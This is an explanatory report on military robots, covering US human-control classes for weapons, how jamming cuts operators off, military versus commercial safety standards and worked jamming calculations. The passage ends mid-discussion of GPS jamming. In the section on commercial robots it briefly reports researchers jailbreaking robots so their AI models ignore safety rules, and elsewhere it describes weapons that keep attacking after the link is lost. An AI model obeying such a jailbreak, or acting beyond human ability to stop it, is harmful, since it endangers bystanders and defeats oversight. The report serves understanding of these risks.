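# Military Robots Under Attack: Robustness and Human Oversight

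## Military robots and the terms for human control

Military robots are machines that sense their surroundings and act with some independence from the people who send them out. They include aerial drones, ground vehicles, boats, submarines and guided munitions. Armed forces have used simple versions for decades. Newer ones carry AI models that recognise objects, plan routes and coordinate several machines, which makes them a kind of embodied AI, meaning AI that senses and acts in the physical world through a machine. In their survey *Embodied AI*, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) place the field where robotics and AI agents overlap. Embodied AI differs from a factory arm, which has little ability to reason, and from a chatbot, which has no body. The survey deals mainly with civilian machines, but the researchers judged that fully autonomous robots were not yet widely used in combat.

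An army or navy wants a military robot to keep working while an enemy jams its radio, feeds it false signals, hacks it or shoots at it. It also wants people to stay in charge of any force the robot uses. These requirements are compatible much of the time, but they conflict when the robot loses contact with its operator.

### Four machines

A bomb-disposal robot is typically a small tracked vehicle with cameras and a mechanical arm. A technician steers it from a safe distance. A surveillance drone carries cameras or radio receivers and sends back what it picks up. In their usual form, neither attacks anything, though what a surveillance drone finds may well lead to an attack by other means.

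The other two examples are weapons. Phalanx is a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun that American warships use against missiles and aircraft that have got past the fleet's other defences. According to the U.S. Navy fact sheet *MK 15* (2021), it entered service in 1980 and fires 4,500 rounds a minute from a magazine of 1,550, enough for about twenty seconds of fire. A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead. It can circle over an area until it or its operator finds a target, then flies into the target and explodes. One such munition, the Altius-700M, made by the American company Anduril Industries, carries up to 33 pounds of payload and can stay in the air for 75 minutes, according to a company release in ASDNews' *ALTIUS-700M Hits All Targets in Successful Test of Largest Loitering Munition* (2024).

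The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, covers weapons that select or engage targets with some autonomy. It does not apply to unarmed platforms, such as unarmed surveillance drones, however autonomous they are.

### The steps of an engagement

An engagement is an attack on a particular target, and soldiers often call its steps the kill chain. Macey (2023), in *Anduril Demonstrates Lattice for Mission Autonomy at US Army EDGE23 Exercise*, described an engagement from beginning to end. At Yuma Proving Ground, a US Army test range, a single soldier used Anduril's Lattice software to direct three Altius drones and a larger surveillance drone, the Aerosonde, against a surface-to-air missile site so that a helicopter could land nearby. One Altius served as a decoy, one carried sensors and one carried a warhead.

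The right-hand column below shows what a semi-autonomous weapon may do by itself. In this US class of weapons, an operator chooses the targets.

| Step | At Yuma in 2023 | In a semi-autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Search | The Aerosonde, under software control, swept a wide area for the site's radars | The machine may do it |
| Detect | The Aerosonde picked up signals of interest, and the software sent two Altius drones for a closer look | The machine may do it and alert the operator |
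| Identify | The Altius pair searched for further signals until there was a positive identification | The machine may identify potential targets |
| Track | The pair collected precise data on the site's position | The machine may do it |
| Decide | The soldier designated the site as hostile and authorised a strike | An operator must select the target or the specific group of targets |
| Strike | The armed Altius carried out the attack | The machine may time the shot and steer itself onto the target |
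| Assess | The software sent the Altius with sensors to inspect the damage | The machine may do it |

The directive reserves only the choice of which target to attack for a human operator. A machine may identify something as a missile site, rank it against other targets and decide when to fire. The soldier at Yuma chose the target from a picture assembled by sensors and software, so a misidentification could have led to an authorised strike on the wrong target.

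Designers can require more of the operator than this. In TWZ's *Inside Anduril’s Bolt-M Kamikaze Drone Program*, an Anduril representative says the operator of the company's smaller Bolt-M munition makes four decisions: where to look, what to follow, how to engage and when to strike. The Phalanx gun can run without any operator decisions. It can search, detect, evaluate, track, engage and check for a kill by itself, because a fast missile close to the ship leaves very little time to deliberate. Its manufacturer, RTX, explains in *Last line of defense* that the current version also has control stations where operators can see and identify a target before the gun engages.

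### Three classes and a loop

Directive 3000.09 sorts weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon system is meant to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and attack targets without further input from an operator. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous system whose operator can step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, including when the weapon malfunctions.

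The names can mislead. An "operator-supervised" weapon can pick its own targets and attack them if the operator does nothing, which is more autonomy than the name suggests. The "semi-autonomous" class includes "fire and forget" missiles, which may be impossible to call back after launch, although the name suggests that someone controls the weapon throughout. They qualify because a person chose the target beforehand. Some of these missiles lock on only in flight. For those, the directive relies on tactics and procedures to make it as likely as possible that the seeker will see only the chosen target when it switches on.

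Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous also depends largely on the phrase "specific target group", which covers a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a model of tank. An operator who sends a munition against the column on a certain road is therefore using a semi-autonomous weapon, while one who sends it to attack any tank of that model in the valley has left the selection to the machine. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a less clear case, in which a drone swarm is launched at a tank formation that scouts spotted twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered for cover by the time it arrives. The definition does not settle whether the drones may now hunt the tanks one by one as members of the original group, or whether the commander who approved the first plan would be responsible for a mistake.

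Outside the Pentagon, people more often describe human control in terms of a decision loop. A human in the loop must approve each engagement, while a human on the loop watches and can intervene. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches "in the loop" to semi-autonomous weapons, "on the loop" to operator-supervised ones and "out of the loop" to full autonomy. It also stresses that the US classes depend on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, not on how sophisticated the technology is.

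The match is usable but inexact. Under the semi-autonomous definition, a single decision can cover a whole formation of tanks, which is less control than approving each engagement. People in the industry use the terms even more loosely. Aerospace America's *Anduril Industries Talks Autonomy, Fury’s History-Making Flight and What Comes Next* describes a public discussion where someone asked an Anduril manager how autonomous fighter aircraft would avoid attacking friendly ones. The manager promised a human "on the loop" who could make the final decisions on which targets to engage. By the usual definition, a person who makes the final decision on each target is in the loop.

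US policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not insist on either arrangement. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains in a separate note that a person can exercise that judgment by assessing the setting and deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates autonomously. Many other states and campaigners favour "meaningful human control", under which people must understand, direct and be able to stop a weapon's use of force. The American definitions given here date from January 2023 and may not last, because President Trump told the Pentagon in June 2026 to rewrite the directive, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

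### One drone in several classes

Because the classes are based on the operator's role, one machine can fall into different classes depending on how people set it up and use it. Anduril, for example, offers its Altius aircraft for surveillance, relaying communications and strikes, among other jobs. With only cameras on board, the Altius is an unarmed platform, which the directive does not cover. When it carries a warhead, its class depends on who picks the target.

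The armed Altius appears to have the abilities of an autonomous weapon. Aviation Week's *Anduril Introduces Loitering Munition Warheads For Altius Drones* reports that when Anduril introduced the armed versions, it claimed the aircraft had already demonstrated target recognition and coordinated strikes, with one operator controlling several at once. Crews can program it before take-off to search for a target, find it and strike it with no remote pilot, according to Michigan Public's *He created Oculus headsets as a teenager* (2024), a republished NPR story. Used this way, the Altius would be an autonomous weapon. It would be operator-supervised if the crew could also watch the attack and call it off, and Anduril has marketed it as having an "operator on the loop".

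Accounts of how people operate the drone suggest that it belongs in the semi-autonomous class. Just Security cites a 2023 interview in which Anduril's chief executive said that once the drone has identified a possible target, the operator makes the final decision to engage or abort. The soldier at Yuma did much the same. In its release on the 700M, about a test in Utah with live warheads, the company promises that the operator keeps "decisive control over tasking and terminal execution". According to Roaten (2026), in *US Army to fire armed LRPM from BlackHawk for Project Convergence*, the US Army has since been testing the same munition in Morocco, where programme staff launched it and handed it over to soldiers for the final phase. Nearly all of this evidence comes from the manufacturer or from exercises, so it is weaker than a record of combat use would be.

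A setting may determine which of two classes a weapon belongs to. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Sneak Peek* describes a simulated mission with Anduril's software for combat drones, in which planners can draw a boundary for the drones to patrol and require a person's authorisation before any engagement. Without that requirement, the same aircraft would presumably engage on its own. Under the directive, a weapon with both modes generally needs the same senior approval as an autonomous one.

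This also means outsiders may be unable to tell which class a weapon was in when someone used it. A 2021 United Nations report discussed the use of the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone, against supply convoys and retreating fighters in Libya, with no data link between the drone and an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drone had acted fully autonomously. The manufacturer, STM, disputes that and says a human operator is meant to carry out the Kargu-2's strikes.

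### Why a lost link divides the two demands

A robot that must keep working under attack needs robustness, the ability to keep performing acceptably when conditions are degraded or an enemy is interfering. The directive's glossary lists jamming, spoofing, decoys, cyber-attacks and degraded communications as causes of "failure", alongside ordinary coding errors. The same entry rules out achieving safety by never engaging targets, since minimising failures "does not mean" reducing the risk as far as possible in that way.

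Early in the war with Russia, Ukrainian soldiers fixed grenades to civilian drones, and a $1,000 drone could sometimes destroy a tank worth millions. Russian forces responded by jamming, which drowns a radio signal in noise. NPR reported in the Michigan Public story that a remotely piloted drone is useless once jamming cuts it off from its pilot. One remedy is to have the drone carry out more steps of the engagement itself. The Congressional Research Service gives the same rationale for lethal autonomous weapons in general, that they could operate where communications are poor or absent.

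An enemy can jam a loitering munition's link while it is still looking for a target. With a human in the loop, the munition cannot receive approval to attack, so it has to circle, turn back or come down. The enemy has then defeated it with a radio transmitter, although people are still in charge of it. With a human on the loop, the munition needs no approval and can carry on, but the operator can no longer stop it. The munition receives no signal whether the operator is content with the attack or the enemy is jamming the link. Jamming therefore turns a supervised weapon into an unsupervised one, unless the designers have programmed it to break off when the link drops.

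Some weapons act on their own only to finish an attack that a person has already ordered. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, could pursue a selected target after losing the data link. In Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian raid on airfields deep inside Russia in June 2025, operators picked the final targets on their screens, and the drones could adjust their flight paths even after losing the signal. Both examples come from Just Security and fit the semi-autonomous class. The weakness of these weapons is that circumstances can change between the decision and the impact. If an ambulance pulls up beside the target after the link is lost, the operator may not see it and cannot intervene.

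Ukrainian intelligence described Russia's V2U munition as able to perceive, select and engage targets without an operator, even where jamming blocks radio control. Jamming the link has little effect on such a weapon, and nobody reviews its choice of target.

The seriousness of the conflict depends on the standard of control. If the standard is "appropriate" human judgment, a commander can exercise it before launch, and a weapon that then hunts through the jamming may comply. Meaningful human control includes the ability to stop the weapon, which is lost when the link fails. Anduril's chief executive, Brian Schimpf, told NPR that AI weapons are "not about taking humans out of the loop" and should make human decision-makers more effective and more accountable. His claim is more plausible at Yuma, where the soldier could reach the drones, than over a jammed front line. There, the selling point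 of the Altius is that it needs no guidance after launch, and a drone used that way has a human in the loop only until takeoff.

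## How military requirements differ from commercial ones

Commercial robots also lose their radio links, meet situations their designers never expected and sometimes hurt people. Much of the engineering for these problems carries over to military machines. Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Software-Defined Defence* that armed forces should start from methods that the car, manufacturing and energy industries have proved, then work out what those methods lack when an enemy is present. The researchers work at fortiss, a German institute that offers to partner on this work, so they have some interest in the transfer looking feasible.

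| | Commercial robot | Military robot |
|---|---|---|
| Source of failure | Faults, wear, human error and rare events, with occasional vandals and hackers | The same, plus an enemy who looks for weaknesses and exploits them repeatedly |
| Safe state | Usually a stop | Often continued operation with reduced abilities |
| Communications | Usually available | The enemy may cut them at the worst moment |
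| People nearby | The robot must avoid hurting anyone | Friendly troops, civilians and enemy fighters, some of whom want the robot to misidentify them |
| Physical environment | The operator chooses or controls it | The mission dictates it and the enemy alters it |
| Legal regime | Product-safety law, permits, recalls and lawsuits | The law of armed conflict and the armed forces' own rules |
| Data | Large records of ordinary operation | Few records of combat, which go out of date as the enemy adapts |
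| Pace of change | The company decides when to update | The enemy forces many of the updates |

### Average risk and the worst case

Commercial safety figures are mostly averages. In 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, compared Waymo's driverless taxis with human drivers. Over roughly 50 million miles, the taxis had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

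A figure like this adds up the harm across all the situations a robot meets and gives each one a weight according to how often it occurs. If P(s) is the probability of situation s, and L(s) is the loss when the robot meets it, then:

Average risk = Σ P(s) × L(s), summed over all situations s

A commercial developer tries to keep this sum below some limit, such as the crash rate of human drivers. A very rare situation adds little to the sum, even if the robot handles it badly, unless the harm is enormous.

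The sum also depends on where the robot works. The institute found that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). Differences between the cities' human drivers may explain part of the gap. A robotaxi company can choose which cities and roads to use, but an army has much less choice because the enemy influences which situations its robots face.

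Let A be the set of situations that the enemy can create with the equipment, money and knowledge it has. They might involve jamming, smoke, decoys or images altered to fool an AI model. The quantity that matters is then:

Worst-case risk = max L(s), taken over all situations s in A

The probabilities have dropped out, because the enemy picks the situation. In a real battle some things still vary by chance, such as the weather. If c stands for those chance conditions and a for the enemy's action, an engineer can average over c and take the worst case over a:

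Worst-case risk = max over a in A of Σ P(c) × L(c, a)

An enemy who can wait for fog before acting is even more dangerous. The maximum then moves inside the sum, giving Σ P(c) × max L(c, a), which is never lower than the value with the maximum outside the sum and is usually higher.

Suppose that a drone's recognition software labels a truck as empty ground when the truck is under a certain kind of netting in low sunlight, and that this error occurs in 1 of every 10,000 scenes. A crew whose drone examines 500 scenes a day would encounter the error about once every twenty days. A tester who checked 10,000 random scenes would have a 37% chance of never seeing the error.

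Now suppose the enemy notices that trucks parked this way survive, and reproduces the scene in one encounter out of ten. The error rate becomes 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.0001, or 10.009%, about a thousand times what it was. The developer might then make the software ten times better on ordinary scenes, so that it errs in only 1 of 100,000. But if the netting problem remains, the error rate in the field falls only to 10.0009%, a change too small for drone crews to notice.

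Sending more drones helps less against a staged scene than against chance errors, because two drones with the same software, looking at the same scene, would both miss a truck every time. If they failed independently, both would miss it in one encounter out of 100 million.

The example holds only if the enemy can find and recreate the weakness, and either may be difficult. The enemy cannot see what the software reports, and the error may depend on an exact angle of the sun. But an enemy can capture a drone and experiment on it, or record which trucks the drones hit. Sofia and colleagues warn that an adversary can use false sensor signals, decoys, electronic interference or corrupted training data to look for the conditions that testing left out.

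An enemy with enough missiles can destroy any robot, so no design can withstand the literal worst case. The formula becomes useful only once designers have decided what belongs in A, meaning what they expect the enemy to be able to do and at what cost. Averages are still of some use in war. A commander who sends a hundred cheap drones may reasonably care about how many get through on average, assuming the enemy uses its best countermeasure. Relying on an average is harder to accept when the loss is a strike on civilians.

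### Stopping and carrying on

When a factory robot meets conditions its makers have not checked, it can usually stop, which engineers call fail-stop behaviour. Once the arm is still, it can no longer hit anyone, and the factory loses some production. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the current edition of the main international standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, has separate clauses on emergency, protective and normal stops, and on limiting the time and distance a robot takes to halt. It also covers holding a position and moving an arm without drive power. These matter because a stopped arm can still drop its load or pin someone against a wall.

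Stopping is usually safe for a robotaxi, but it matters whether the car pulls over or stays where it is. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) recounts how a driverless taxi dragged a pedestrian across a San Francisco street because its software misjudged the situation and started to pull over when it should have stayed still. The operator later paid a settlement of several million dollars. Staying still can also block a road. Motor1's *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’* describes a driver who spent 50 minutes behind two motionless Waymos at a junction before calling the police.

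A company can apply the same remedy to a whole fleet. On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, California. Separately, a Waymo car in San Francisco tried to get around police cars that were holding back traffic. On November 11, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). It kept testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel and still carried passengers on city streets. The company later recalled 4,488 robotaxis over 11 entries into closed freeway lanes, and in late November it still had no final fix (Hale, 2026, *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*).

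The case suggests that commercial safety is not only about averages. By Waymo's own count, its cars had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles, and it said the recent incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. The regulator acted anyway, reasoning somewhat as a military engineer would, because the cars kept failing in one recognisable kind of place.

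The remedy, however, has no real equivalent in war. Passengers could take slower roads while Waymo worked on the problem, and California will lift its restriction once the company shows that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles. An army whose robots have a similar weakness may have to keep using them. Waymo had also paused freeway rides in May over similar incidents, made changes and gradually resumed the service from late July. Those changes proved inadequate even though road crews, unlike an enemy, were not trying to defeat them.

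A ground robot carrying ammunition to the front becomes an easy target if it halts on an open road because its sensors give conflicting readings. It may also block the vehicles behind it, and if the enemy captures it, the army loses the ammunition, the radio and a copy of the software. A fixed-wing drone cannot stop in the air, so it must keep flying, land or crash. An enemy who learns what makes a robot stop can defeat it with little effort.

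For these reasons, Sofia and colleagues conclude that in defence, and in crisis management more broadly, continuing in a degraded state is often better than halting, since "inaction can itself be a mission failure". Their design has separate modes for before, during and after a mission, and the robot can adjust during operation how much risk it accepts. A robot with a broken camera might slow down and rely on its other sensors, or return by a route it has already driven. It might accept a higher risk of collision under fire than in the depot. Civilian engineers sometimes have to plan for continued operation too, most obviously in crewed aircraft, where losing a vital function can kill everyone on board.

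The drawback of this approach is that the robot would accept more risk when it is least certain of its surroundings. Designers can limit the danger by treating movement and weapons separately, so that a robot with damaged sensors continues to drive but cannot fire. Sofia and colleagues favour something close to this when an operator is out of reach. They want the robot's fallback behaviour to be cautious by default, to return control to the operator as soon as the link comes back, and to include the ability to abort a mission by itself.

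### Communications, people and terrain

Commercial operators tend to assume that they can reach their machines. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that robotaxis still depend on many people behind the scenes, including remote staff who step in when a car has trouble. California's 2026 rules also depend on manufacturers staying in contact with their cars. When emergency officials send an electronic request, the manufacturer must direct its cars to leave or avoid an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*.

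Military engineers have to plan for links that fail for seconds or for hours. Jamming is one cause, but Sofia and colleagues also list hills that block the signal and satellites that pass out of view. They point out that some common network protocols fail silently under these conditions, so a sender may get no warning that its message never arrived. One remedy they discuss is to have each network node store a message and pass it on when a path opens. This can work for a status report or a map update, but an order to break off an attack may arrive too late.

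Dealing with nearby people is simpler for a commercial robot than for an armed one. The ISO standard includes methods for robots that share a workspace with people, such as monitoring the distance to a person and slowing or stopping the robot in time, or limiting the force with which it can touch anyone. Both methods treat every person the same. An armed robot, or the operator who relies on its sensors, has to tell a soldier from a civilian and a fighter from someone who is surrendering or wounded. Some of those people have good reason to hide what they are. An unarmed bomb-disposal robot is much closer to the factory case, although it works near explosives.

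A military robot's surroundings are also harder to predict. A factory owner can level the floor, control the lighting and fence off the robot. A soldier may drop a military robot off a truck, and it may then have to cross mud, salt water or ground that shelling has changed since it was last mapped. Developers cannot easily make up for this in simulation. Perlo and colleagues describe a persistent "reality gap", in which models trained in simulated worlds fail to behave as intended in the physical one.

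### Data and the pace of change

Robotaxi companies learn from large amounts of ordinary driving, which they need because crashes are rare. California requires 50,000 miles of testing at each phase for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). At Waymo's measured rate of 1.28 crashes per million miles, a car would average 0.06 crashes in 50,000 miles, compared with 0.2 at the human rate. Driving that distance without a crash is therefore weak evidence that the car is safer than a human driver, and only the tens of millions of miles that follow can settle the question.

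Armed forces rarely have a comparable record. Combat is intermittent, much of the data is secret, and units under fire do not always write down what went wrong. In exercises, friendly troops imitate the enemy as they understand it. Even good combat data loses value when the enemy changes its jammers or camouflage. Commercial data ages too. Reimer cautioned that Waymo's software and vehicles change constantly, so data from older miles may not reflect its current cars. Unlike an army facing an enemy, however, the company controls most of those changes.

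Sofia and colleagues call the military version of this problem the "lifecycle paradox". Armed forces buy large platforms that last for decades, but software needs changes within days or weeks, and AI models sometimes within hours. European defence ministries long accepted purchasing cycles of 10 to 20 years. In Ukraine, the ability to rewrite software quickly has influenced battlefield results within months. A commercial developer who doubts an update can usually hold it back, but a drone unit facing a new jammer loses aircraft every day it waits, so it is under pressure to accept software backed by less evidence.

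### What the main standards cover

Neither part of ISO 10218 applies to military robots. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and Part 2 covers the applications and work cells that companies build around it. The scope statement in ISO's *Robotics* (2025) excludes "military (defence)" uses from Part 1, along with underwater, law-enforcement, airborne and space robots, and ISO excludes the same uses from Part 2. The 2025 edition of Part 1 requires more than 20 safety functions, while the 2011 edition required only a few, according to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*. It also adds cybersecurity requirements, but only where security affects the robot's safety, as The Robot Report explains.

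UL 4600 is an American standard for vehicles that drive themselves without human supervision. It requires the developer to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe for its intended use. It does not prescribe a driving test or set a maximum crash rate. Military developers could use the same method, but their safety case would have to cover what the enemy might do, and its reliability would be limited by how well they could predict that.

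MIL-STD-882E, the US military's standard for system safety, covers weapons and other equipment throughout their lives. Engineers list the hazards, rate each one by severity and probability, and reduce the risk, and an official with the right authority accepts what remains. The standard addresses mishaps, meaning unintended death, injury or damage. In its example figures, a mishap is "improbable" if its chance is below one in a million over the life of an item. This category suits a part that wears out, but it can mislead if an enemy can cause the same event on purpose.

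Nobody can estimate the probability of software failure well, so the standard requires more thorough analysis and testing when software has more control over dangerous hardware and the possible harm is more severe. Software that controls such hardware with no possibility of timely intervention gets the highest control rating. This approach avoids false precision about rare errors, but it does not assess whether an enemy can trigger one.

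Two other US military standards deal with physical conditions. MIL-STD-810 describes laboratory tests for conditions such as heat, cold, rain, humidity, salt fog, sand, dust, vibration and shock. Engineers select and adjust the tests to suit the equipment's expected use, so two products that meet the standard may have passed quite different tests. MIL-STD-461 limits the electromagnetic interference that equipment gives off and sets how much it must tolerate from outside. Its main purpose is to let radios, radars and computers work side by side on one ship or vehicle. It generally does not require a radio receiver to withstand strong signals at the frequency it is tuned to, which is where a jammer would transmit. A drone can therefore pass both standards and still fail when jammed, so armed forces have to set and test requirements for resisting enemy action separately.

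### The European Union's military exclusion

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the broadest AI law that civilian robot makers face in Europe. Under Article 2(3), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, the Act does not apply to AI systems to the extent that they are placed on the market, put into service or used "with or without ...". This exclusion applies regardless of the type of entity involved, so it covers private contractors as well as armies.

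The Act's preamble justifies the exclusion on the grounds that defence policy is subject to public international law, which Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24* describes as the "more appropriate legal framework". Military robots therefore fall under another body of law, but that law mostly governs what armed forces do with a weapon. It has nothing comparable to the Act's detailed duties for the companies that build and sell AI systems.

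The exclusion depends more on how a machine is used than on the machine itself. If an army scouts trenches with the same model of drone that electricity companies buy for inspections, the army's use falls outside the Act, even if nobody has modified the drone, according to the passage of the recital that DATUREX reproduces. The sale to electricity companies is still covered, because the word "exclusively" keeps products with both civilian and military purposes within the Act. National security is harder to delimit. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* notes that it is difficult to separate from public security, and a drone that patrols a border might serve both.

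Civilian rules also depend heavily on what a product is for. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, an AI system has a safety function when its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. Functions meant solely for convenience or better performance do not count. This distinction is workable when the danger comes from faults, but a hacker may get into a robot through a convenience feature.

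### Commercial robots that people attack

Commercial robots do have adversaries. Thieves want their parts or cargo, vandals damage them and hackers try to take them over. Perlo and colleagues report that researchers have "jailbroken" commercially available robots, which means they got the AI model controlling the robot to ignore its safety rules. An attacker could use this to make a four-legged robot carry out a harmful task or a vehicle drive into people. The worst-case formula applies to these attacks as it does to an enemy army. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco found that they could immobilise a driverless car by putting a traffic cone on its bonnet, and they did this to many cars. Like the truck under the netting, this situation hardly ever arose by chance, but the protesters made it routine.

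Commercial operators have more ways to respond, however. In July 2026, NPR's *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns* (Neuman, 2026) reported that the company disabled a car and alerted the police after two 15-year-olds had allegedly been drinking and firing toy guns from it. A commercial operator can also claim on its insurance, sue the attacker or withdraw from a neighbourhood where attacks keep happening. Soldiers cannot call the police when their robot is attacked, and disabling it may be what the enemy wants. Jamming and decoys are also generally lawful in war, and the people who use them have a state's money and laboratories.

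The requirements therefore depend less on who owns the robot than on who is attacking it and how the operator can respond. If a hostile state attacked a civilian robot fleet, the owner would face an opponent of military strength. Sofia and colleagues already see this in energy and communications networks, which come to resemble military command systems under sustained cyber-attack. By contrast, a robot arm that stacks crates in an army depot far from the front faces mostly ordinary faults and can safely stop when something goes wrong. ISO 10218 would suit it well, even though the standard's scope excludes military uses.

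## Attacks on a robot's communications, navigation and software

Most military robots receive their orders by radio, and many use satellite signals to find their position. An enemy can interfere with both kinds of signal from kilometres away, using equipment that is much cheaper than a missile.

### How jamming works

Whether a jammer succeeds depends on how strong its noise and the wanted signal are when they reach the receiving antenna, and engineers compare the two with the jam-to-signal ratio, J/S. In free space, with no hills or reflections, and with equal antenna gains and bandwidth for the transmitter and the jammer, the ratio is:

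J/S = (Pj / Ps) × (ds / dj)²

J and S are the jamming power and signal power that arrive at the receiver. Pj and Ps are the powers that the jammer and the operator's transmitter send out, and dj and ds are their distances from the receiver. The distances are squared because a signal that travels twice as far arrives with a quarter of the power. Teaching slides in the U.S. Air Force Academy's *Electronic Warfare* present the same relation inverted, with a term for each antenna.

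Suppose a drone is 10 km from a 1 W control transmitter and 2 km from a 10 W jammer:

J/S = (10 / 1) × (10 / 2)² = 10 × 25 = 250

The jamming arrives 250 times stronger than the command signal, an advantage of about 24 dB. Distance contributes more to this advantage than power does. To match the jammer's signal strength at the drone, the operator would need a 250 W transmitter, which would be easier for the enemy to locate, or would have to come within about 630 metres of the drone.

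This is why even a weak jammer can protect a tank or a gun. Russian units place portable jammers with a radius of 200 to 300 metres around valuable equipment, according to Kateryna Bondar's study *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington. When a robot is 200 metres from a 1 W jammer, the jammer's signal is 34 dB stronger than the signal from an operator's 1 W transmitter 10 km away.

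Ground robots are more vulnerable to jamming than the formula suggests. When both antennas are low, reflections from the ground make a signal fade with roughly the fourth power of distance. JED's *Jamming Efficacy of Communications Links* uses this model for land radios. With antennas of equal height, the jammer's advantage in the example would rise from 24 dB to 38 dB. In one of JED's cases, a jammer is 4 km from a receiver, and the operator has to be within about 2.5 km of the receiver for the operator's signal to match the jammer's. Moving the jammer 1 km closer cuts that distance to about 1.9 km.

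The textbook *EW 102* explains that an enemy must jam the receiver on a drone to block the operator's commands, but the receiver at the ground station to block the drone's video. The ground station is usually much further from the jammer than the drone is, so the enemy may break only the command link. The operator could then see clearly on video that the drone is approaching the wrong target but be unable to stop it.

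### Spreading and hopping

The main defence is to spread a signal over a much wider band than the message needs. In direct-sequence spread spectrum, the transmitter multiplies each bit by a fast code of N short pulses, known as chips. The receiver multiplies whatever arrives by the same code. This squeezes the wanted signal back into a narrow band, but it smears the jamming across the wide one, so the receiver can filter most of it out. The benefit is the processing gain, which the U.S. Air Force Academy's *EP for Communications* defines as:

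Processing gain in decibels = 10 × log10(N)

A code of 64 chips gains about 18 dB, which leaves the jammer in the example 6 dB ahead. A code of 1,000 chips gains 30 dB and puts the command signal 6 dB ahead, or four times as strong as the jamming.

Even that may not be enough, because a receiver needs the signal to exceed the noise by some minimum. *EW 102* therefore subtracts this minimum and the system's losses from the processing gain to get the jamming margin, the highest J/S at which the link still works. If the losses are 2 dB and the receiver needs 10 dB, a link with 1,000 chips per bit has a margin of 18 dB, so the 24 dB jammer still breaks it. The designer would need a gain of 36 dB, or about 4,000 chips per bit.

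Spreading also uses more radio spectrum. At 4,000 chips per bit, a command link carrying 1,000 bits a second occupies a practical 4 MHz or so, but a video link carrying 2 million bits a second would need about 8 GHz, which is impractical. Spreading can therefore protect a stop command much more easily than the video an operator needs to decide whether to send it.

Another method is frequency hopping, in which both radios jump between channels in an order that only they know. *Ultra-CAN* (2026), a study of drone links, modelled a radio that hops among eight channels. A jammer fixed on a quarter of the band hit 25% of the radio's transmissions, and one that swept blindly through the channels hit about 12%. A jammer that covered the whole band hit all of them, but it had to divide its power among eight channels, which made it 9 dB weaker in each. The hardest jammer to counter listens for the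 current channel and follows the radio there, which works if it can react before the radio hops again.

Encryption stops the enemy from reading a message, but an encrypted signal is as easy to jam as an unencrypted one.

### Why satellite positioning is easy to jam

GPS already uses spread spectrum, yet it is one of the easiest signals to jam because the satellites are so far away. By the time their signals reach an ordinary antenna, they are weaker than the receiver's own thermal noise, as GPS World notes. A satellite orbits about 20,200 km up, and its civilian signal is about as strong as one from a 500 W transmitter that radiates equally in all directions. For a 1 W jammer 10 km from the receiver:

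J/S = (1 / 500) × (20,200 / 10)² ≈ 8,200, or 39 dB

The civilian signal's processing gain is about 43 dB, which leaves only 4 dB, less than most receivers need. This rough calculation agrees with the figure given by Safran, a seller of navigation equipment, that a 1 W jammer can deny GPS out to 10 km or more.

Better antennas recover some of the loss. A controlled reception pattern antenna combines signals from several small elements to cancel those from a jammer's direction while letting satellite signals through. Russia has moved from four to 16 elements in its Kometa antennas, and it fits some glide bombs with two 16-element antennas. Jamming all 32 elements requires interference from at least 32 directions at once, according to Texty.org.ua's *Why Russian guided bombs are becoming more accurate* (2026). In Livingstone's *Russia is giving its drones bigger antennas to beat Ukrainian jamming*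 (2026), officials and experts say Ukraine now needs roughly twice as many jammers to stop each upgraded Russian Shahed attack drone.

Militarnyi's *Researchers* (2026) describes how Texty.org.ua, a Ukrainian data-journalism outlet, tried to measure the effect on bombs by counting craters in satellite images. In an area near Selidovo in June 2025, 285 of 704 craters lay outside open fields, in places where troops are more likely to shelter. If the bombs had landed at random, about 218 would have hit such places, so they were hit 1.3 times as often as expected by chance. In part of the Huliaipole front between May and July 2026, the ratio ranged from nearly 2 to 3.5.

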